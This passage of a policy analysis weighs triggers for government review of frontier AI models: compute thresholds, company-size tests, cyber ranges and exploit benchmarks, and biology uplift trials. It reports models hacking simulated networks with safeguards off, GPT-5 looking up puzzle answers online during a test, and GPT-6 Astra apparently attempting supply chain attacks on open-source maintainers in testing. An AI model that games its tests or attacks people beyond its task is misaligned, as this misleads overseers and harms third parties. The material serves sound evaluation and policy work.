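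New York's 2025 version would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the chip prices used earlier, training this student model would cost about $1.3 million, or $6.8 million including the creation of the training text. Even that clause would therefore have covered it only if the cost of creating the text counted. The clause had the advantage of not depending on the student's size, and a lower compute threshold would not easily fill the gap left by its removal.

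A training total also leaves out the computing used to run the model, which Ho and colleagues note often has a large effect on benchmark scores. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each simulated attack. Producing that many with the example model would take about 8 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the computing used to train it. An attacker could use a hundred times as much on one target and get much further without changing the model's legal status.

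### Compute as a first filter, and lines that move

Many of these weaknesses matter less if officials use compute only to choose which models to test. In the earlier hypothetical year, a compute threshold might select 20 of the 50 models, including 4 of the 5 that warrant review. Officials would avoid 30 tests with almost no effort, but they would never test the fifth model, which might be a distilled one.

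A threshold used this way should therefore be low, because a harmless model that exceeds it only needs a quick test. The state laws have a reason to set it higher, since developers take on legal duties for every model above it. The EU can also designate models below its threshold, so it can catch some of the models the threshold misses, but only if officials learn about them some other way.

Another answer is to keep revising the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing a rule that would burden it, although a large developer can also handle the paperwork more easily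 than a new competitor.

David Sacks, the White House adviser who supported the 30-day review, objected in October to a bill with the lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He is probably right that more companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. But because training methods are improving, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will also be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. A revenue test would address much of his objection by exempting small companies, though they would lose the exemption if they grew large enough.

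Lawmakers also have to decide which models the compute threshold is meant to cover. To cover only the most advanced ones, they should raise it as the leading developers use more compute. Covering every model above a certain level of danger would instead require lowering it as methods improve, which would bring in more models each year, including many that add little risk.

A law could lower the compute threshold automatically, but nobody knows the right rate. A threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to about 6 × 10^24 after two years if it were cut fourfold each year, and to 2.5 × 10^23 if it were cut twentyfold each year. Regularly reviewing the threshold against the latest models seems safer.

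California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the guesses about Claude showed. The department can only make recommendations, so any change needs a new law. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

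### Covering developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of deciding model by model. A company's annual spending on AI research and development could trigger oversight, which would cover how it tests, secures and uses its models in general.

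If the rule depended on a developer's spending, it would not matter that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A large developer could not avoid the rule by distilling a big model into a small one or by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The rule would also cover models that the developer uses only internally. Officials could check spending against audited accounts, which is easier than checking a count of operations. But a large developer may produce dozens of versions of a model in a year, and officials would still need a way to choose which ones to test.

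The revenue test in the state laws is a partial step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute line. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, gives more weight to the company. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which supports the bill, explains that it covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, and the low compute line mainly excludes companies that do other kinds of AI work.

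Triggers based on company size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The efficiency estimates give a rough idea of how soon that could happen. At $2 per chip-hour, the example model costs about $130 million to train today. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, training a model with the same ability would cost about $22 million after one year and less than $4 million after two, far below any spending or revenue threshold now in use.

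Those figures probably understate the difficulty, because they cover only the final training run and leave out failed experiments, staff and data. The best methods may also remain trade secrets inside the large companies. Distillation makes the task easier, because a small company can gain some of a large model's ability without knowing how its developer trained it. If the small company then releases an open-weight model, officials will have had no reason, from its accounts or training records, to examine the model before release, and they could have learned what it can do only by testing it.

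## Cyber benchmarks and simulated attacks

Officials can learn little from training compute about whether a model can hack. A cyber test measures that ability directly, and Executive Order 14409 relies on one, although the test's contents are secret. The public tests that officials could choose from range from short puzzles to simulated company networks that would take a human expert 20 hours or more to break into. The realistic tests cost more to build and run, but in 2026 they have also best distinguished the leading models from one another.

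### Puzzles, software flaws and whole networks

| Test | What the model receives | How testers score it | Threat it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | A small, self-contained system that hides a piece of text, the "flag" | Pass or fail, depending on whether the model submits the right flag | The separate skills that an attacker needs |
| Finding a flaw | Real software | Whether the model finds a serious flaw that was not in its training data | An attacker who discovers a weakness before the software's maker repairs it |
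| Building an exploit | Real software with a known flaw | How much control over the software the finished attack gains | An attacker who turns a flaw into a working weapon |
| Cyber range | Access to a simulated network, and a goal | Steps completed, or whether the model reaches the goal | An intruder who takes over an organisation |

Puzzles are cheap to run, and testers can repeat them many times. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Scoring is simple but not foolproof. When CAISI read the records of its tests on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the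 answer online.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and the model builds the most powerful attack it can. Partial success counts, on a scale from crashing the program to taking full control of it.

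ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so a high score does not show that a model can find one. Xint, which sells AI security testing, tested that skill in *The falling cost of a hack*. It had seven publicly available models look for a critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data. By September 2026, one model found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. The fall in cost is very large, though this is a single flaw and Xint has a product to sell.

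Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine these skills over a long operation. "The Last Ones", the 32-step UK AISI simulation that Mythos Preview completed in April, has about 20 machines in four linked networks. Models receive credit for each step they finish, so testers can compare models that never complete the attack.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI published two cyber evaluations in July 2026, the month after the reported pause in its public reports. The first was CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight Chinese model. The second, written jointly with the British institute, was UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Neither shows that CAISI has gone back to publishing reviews of new American models, but both use American models for comparison.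 The GLM-5.2 report gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | CTF-Archive (puzzles) | ExploitBench (exploits) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | 21.4 |

A 50% threshold on the exploit test would catch only Mythos Preview, while the same threshold on the puzzles would also catch GPT-5.5. This helps explain a dispute from the spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to a range of cyber benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview. They were right about the puzzles, where the gap between the two models is within the margin of error, but Mythos Preview was well ahead at building exploits, which was Anthropic's main worry.

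CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into a single cyber score. On this scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task has odds of 1 to 9, so a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9, or a 53% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. A government could set its threshold on such a scale and replace individual tests as they stop being useful. But the score is less certain when it is based on little evidence, and CAISI had only ExploitBench results for Kimi K3.

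### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones over ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. UK AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

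By mid-August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. Kimi K3 had also completed it, in 1 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and its designers had planted a route through the network for models to find.

UK AISI spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, reports the first results. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for office work, system management and research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Nobody planted a way in. Testers told the model to gain administrative control of the research network and gave it no other guidance.

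| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which does not prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would do this less than 5% of the time.

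GPT-5.6 Sol's failure makes the result more informative because it shows that the range was not simply easy. Shorter tests had barely separated the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on short network attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. An official who saw only those scores might have concluded that the newer model needed no special attention.

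Several features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a well-defended company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the caveats in UK AISI's technical report. The network ran automated protection software but had no security staff or AI system to respond to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so the test measured their ability to get in from outside less well than its designers intended.

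The testers also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the same models would be less helpful to the public. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. But UK AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Even with these caveats, progress since April was fast. In under eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weakly defended network to success in every completed run on a much more secure one.

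### Why a small or cheap test misses things

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing budget. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Repeated attempts matter because models are inconsistent. *AgentCyberRange (2026)*, an open set of simulated networks, showed high variation between runs of the same system. Suppose that a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a range, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails all ten attempts is:

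0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

This model would therefore fail every attempt in about 60% of ten-attempt tests. Testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At $168 an attempt, that would cost about $9,900, which a government could afford, but so could a criminal gang. The risk is lower where defenders are watching, because a failed attempt may alert them and help them stop the next one.

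Results also depend on the token budget for each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore all have failed, even though together they use as much computing as one attempt of 100 million. AISI also found that on its shorter tasks, the success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. If each doubling added five percentage points, going from 40% to 60% would take four doublings, or 16 times the budget.

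McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that published tests often use modest computing budgets and allow only one answer. When they let models keep submitting answers, results improved on every benchmark where they examined this. They also found that small budgets underestimate newer models more than older ones, because newer models make better use of extra computing. A government that keeps the same small budget from year to year would therefore underestimate progress.

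The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap "harness", software that gives a model tools and organises its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models alone understates the risk. The firm sells cyber services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the practical problem is real because someone could write a better harness months after officials had cleared a model.

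Any threshold should therefore state the number of attempts, the budget and the tools that go with it.

### Where to draw the line

Even with a good test, officials have to decide which result should trigger a review. The table shows five possible triggers and which models each would have flagged in 2026, based on the published evidence.

| Line | Models it would catch |
|---|---|
| One completion of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and several others |
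| Completion of The Last Ones in at least half of attempts | The newer Mythos Preview and at least one other closed model, but not the April version, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3 |
| A median cost below $200 on Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6 Astra |
| Success on a UK AISI range with active defenders | None so far |
| A better result than any model already public | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |

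A **first-success** threshold would have caught Mythos Preview in time, but its results depend partly on luck. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, so the threshold could easily have missed Kimi K3. The threshold also catches more models as time passes.

Requiring **reliable success** would make the test result depend less on luck, but it would trigger review too late. This threshold would have missed the version of Mythos Preview that prompted the American order. An attacker with many possible targets does not need a reliable model, because one that succeeds three times in ten could still break into about 30 of 100 similar companies. The two versions of Mythos Preview fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so officials would have to test significant updates as well as new models.

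**Cost per success** is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it reflects both price and reliability. A model that costs $168 an attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $3,360 per success, which is little compared with what a criminal might gain from a company. However, a model too expensive to meet the threshold at launch could meet it a few months later if the developer cut its prices. Someone who stole the model would pay only for the hardware.

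**Success against defenders** is the measure closest to an attack on a well-run organisation, but the result depends heavily on the defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges (2026)*, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks, but only 0% to 55% of the time against AI defenders. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% compared with 51%), so Astra's advantage over Sol might shrink against an alert security team.

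Many victims have no team actively defending their systems. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes an attack in February 2026 by someone with little skill who used several commercial AI services. The attacker used stolen passwords to get into devices that had no second login check. A threshold that required a model to beat active defenders would miss the danger to organisations without them.

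**Beating the best public model** measures marginal risk most directly. This threshold would have triggered review of GPT-5.5 even though Mythos Preview had already done as well, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. GPT-6.2 Astra is a borderline case, since it matched GPT-6 Astra's success at less than half the cost. But a developer could escape review by launching just after a rival, and small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model standing out.

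This threshold would also miss Kimi K3, which reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Yet Kimi K3 was more capable than any earlier open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw the weights now that they are public. Officials could compare open-weight models only with other open-weight models. Kimi K3 would then clearly have qualified for review, since GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps.

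Comparison with the best public model seems the best of the five for choosing which models to examine, provided that open-weight models have their own comparison. Reliability, cost and performance against defenders are more useful later, when officials decide what to do about a model.

### What happens when models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. Cyber tests now saturate very quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's warning that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range the first time UK AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

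A fixed line on a saturated test triggers review of every leading model, so it stops helping officials to choose between them. If a government had set a 50% line on ExploitBench in July, only Mythos Preview would have exceeded it among the models in CAISI's table. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, so the test could not show how far beyond the line it was. The same model scored 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Rebuilding the test made it informative again, but a 50% line on the new version would not have triggered review of GPT-6 Astra, which was plainly more capable than Mythos Preview.

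How quickly a threshold becomes outdated also depends on the testing budget. UK AISI estimates how long a task models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The best models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. In February the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would reach a 16-hour threshold in about 14 months if tested on the smaller budget, but in about a month on the larger one. The newest models were improving faster than the estimate.

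As with compute, whether officials should then raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want to identify every model that could harm a poorly defended organisation, the threshold should stay where it is, and the number of models above it will grow.

Older tests are still useful for less capable models. In an analysis covering GLM-5.2, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed leaders by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The Last Ones no longer separates the leading closed models well, but it still showed a clear difference between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A government could therefore keep it as a first test for open-weight models and models from smaller developers, and use newer ranges for the leaders.

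### Developers' own cyber levels

Some developers already have capability thresholds for hacking. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish. The lower level, "High", covers models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

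OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" and had found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. Before the launch, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level. Being unable to rule out "Critical" is a sensible trigger for review, because waiting for proof could delay the review until after the release.

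The evidence for the "Critical" rating is strong but incomplete. UK AISI said the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models, but Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if Zero Energy was less secure than Irregular's hardest targets. The rating therefore depends heavily on what counts as "hardened", which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify.

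Other companies handle cyber thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets its threshold at a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's 2025 policy described dangerous cyber abilities but set no formal threshold for them. The same model could therefore reach the top level at one company and face no formal threshold at another.

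Companies also use these levels to decide how to release a model, which is different from choosing models for review. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) states that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders, because many cyber skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. Those benefits are a good reason to release a model, but they don't justify exempting it from review.

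A government that used OpenAI's "Critical" level as its trigger would not have reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release OpenAI limited in June at the government's request. A "High" trigger would have covered Sol, along with less capable models. With either trigger, the developer would be judging its own product against a definition it could rewrite.

Governments should therefore set their own threshold, using their own tests, but they could also treat developers' ratings as a trigger. If a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the highest level on its own cyber scale, officials have good reason to examine the model whatever the government's test shows. A low rating should never be enough to exempt a model, since that would reward developers for underrating their models.

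## Biology capability as a trigger

Testers can measure a model's hacking skill by letting it attack a simulated company, but a similar test of how much it would help someone make a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Evaluators rely instead on written tests, expert judgement and trials in which people attempt harmless laboratory tasks. These give only indirect evidence, which makes it hard to say what result should trigger a review.

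Evaluators try to estimate uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they have. The leading models can now attack a network by themselves, so cyber tests often don't need a human participant. But biological work usually still needs someone to handle materials and equipment, so the result depends on the person as well as the model.

### Written tests

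In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, explains that written tests were more useful when models did worse than experts, because companies could use the results to help rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, but a high score does not show that a beginner could use the model's knowledge to do biology successfully.

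Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people who used the models. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

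A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the novices' underlying accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so they still got most answers wrong. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests the participants were not using the models to their full ability. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information.

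### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a real laboratory. Three core tasks stood in for the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

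The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Success rate with models ÷ without |
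|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The interval in the first row is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, from models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Each P value is the chance of a gap in the models' favour at least as large as the one observed if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

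Several secondary results favoured the models. Success rates were higher with models in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant across all participants. The group with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight.

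Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with access to the models found them less helpful in week eight than in week two. Using the models more did not predict greater success at growing cells. Two in five of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong.

### What the null result rules out

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The trial rules out the 40.4% rate for people like the participants. With only four completions among 77 people, a true rate above about 13% is hard to reconcile with the data.

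The trial's result does not rule out the relative effect that the researchers expected. They expected a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed predicted, on average, a rise from 12% to 27%. Both are slightly more than a doubling, and a doubling is well within the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

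*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the paper by Active Site's trial team, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. If two more participants with access to models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

The result also may not hold for more skilled users or newer models. Trained biologists might get more from a model, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks. The trial was easier than a real attempt because the laboratory was already equipped and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project, but participants also had less time, since they could work only four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks.

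METR reports that the trial's result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable for the risk from novices using mid-2025 models. A government should be much more cautious about using the trial to exempt a model released in late 2026.

### Evidence on newer models

Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND re-examined the trial's notebooks and chat records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a step that participants could do entirely at a computer, choosing the right materials for one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve people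 succeeded at the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

The models had often given bad advice at this step, so lack of practical skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. Some of the people the models misled might have failed later anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect future trials could find more uplift, though better advice is not yet evidence of better results in a laboratory.

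*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues more generally against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells. But very few completed all three core tasks.

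Automation may lower the practical barrier further. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with it.

Anthropic has run a trial with a 2026 model, but it tested written plans, not laboratory work. According to jc-aiwiki, an online reference site, plans that people wrote with Claude Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with the internet alone. Models are getting better at helping people plan. No laboratory trial comparable to Hong and colleagues' appears to have tested 2026 models.

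Such trials are too slow to run for each release. METR says this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. It proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using the results to judge how far to trust the quick tests that companies run on each model in between.

### Anthropic's two levels

Developers have had to set capability thresholds without waiting for such trials. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

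Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. The table shows how it explained its decisions on CB-2 in 2026.

| Model | Month | Reaches CB-2? | Evidence or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | No | "A much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
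| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | No | Held "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | No | Several disqualifying weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 remained |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | No | Expert teams' best plan scored 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

In June, Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though it fell short of CB-2. A model below its developer's top threshold can therefore still be a serious concern for governments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold, so the decisions in the table may not all rest on the same definition.

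The decision on Mythos 5.2 relied partly on an exercise in which specialists had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, the model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

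Graders estimated that the newer model saved almost twice as much time as one released seven weeks earlier, but even the best plan was still poor on feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below the CB-2 threshold, but asks what score would have put it above. Anthropic's judgement may be sound, but outsiders can't check it because the company has not stated the threshold in numbers.

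Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability: "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Part of the worry is that someone will find a way around the models' present weaknesses, which, as with hacking, could happen after a model has passed its tests. A government could partly address this by reviewing a model again when new tools make it much more useful for biology.

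Anthropic also depends on tests that are hard to repeat. In its outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes how much the company relies on exercises with human participants. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Measuring uplift requires people, but small groups of specialists give noisy results, and a government would struggle to find enough specialists to test every model.

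If governments used CB-1 as their trigger, they would review all of Anthropic's leading recent models. With CB-2, they would so far have reviewed none of them. Neither level would help officials decide which of these models to review, though CB-1 could still separate them from weaker ones.

### Proof of danger, or failure to rule it out

A **demonstrated** trigger applies when evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold. A **precautionary** trigger applies when the developer or the government cannot show that the model is below it.

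Both Anthropic and OpenAI took the precautionary approach in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift, so it applied stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company chose in July to treat its new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards for that level.

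Opus 4 was one of the models in the laboratory trial, so the two approaches can be compared on the same evidence. Suppose a government wants to review any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. Under a demonstrated trigger, it would not have reviewed the models in the trial, because the trial did not show a doubling, but under a precautionary trigger it would have, because the interval extends past a doubling, to 2.62. The results came out in February 2026, long after the models' release.

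A developer that wants to avoid a demonstrated trigger benefits from running a small, weak trial, which will probably find nothing. With a precautionary trigger, however, a weak trial leaves the model under suspicion, so the developer has a reason to run a better one.

Ruling out a doubling would require a much larger trial, however. If 6.6% of novices complete the tasks and models make no difference, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of getting the top of the interval below 2. Few developers could run a trial that large before a launch, so in practice a precautionary trigger would apply to nearly every leading model.

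That is tolerable if the only consequence is a short review. Restrictions that last until a developer proves a model safe are harder to justify, because that proof may never be available. A government could use a precautionary trigger to decide which models to examine, and require stronger evidence before limiting their release.

### Whether the United States should add biology

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. The best reason to add biology is that some biological harm would be irreversible. A software company can fix a flaw and send its customers an update, but nobody can recall a spreading pathogen. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials would not suit such models, because it depends on companies being able to correct mistakes between trials.

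Voluntary action by developers also leaves gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons work. Gounder (2026), a physician, points out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked the conversations voluntarily and that no law provides the same protection. A review trigger could let officials check a model's biological safeguards before public release, though it would not have stopped those users.

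Adding biology as a trigger might not bring many more general-purpose models under review, because those with the strongest biology skills also tend to be good at hacking. It would make more difference for systems built specially for biology, which a cyber test would probably never select. Hong and colleagues expect these systems to make fewer errors than the general models in their trial.

The first argument for waiting to make biology capability a trigger is that it is hard to measure. Written tests would flag every leading model, and laboratory trials would not produce results until months after launch. The second is that a body other than the NSA would have to set the threshold, and it would need its own testers and secure facilities.

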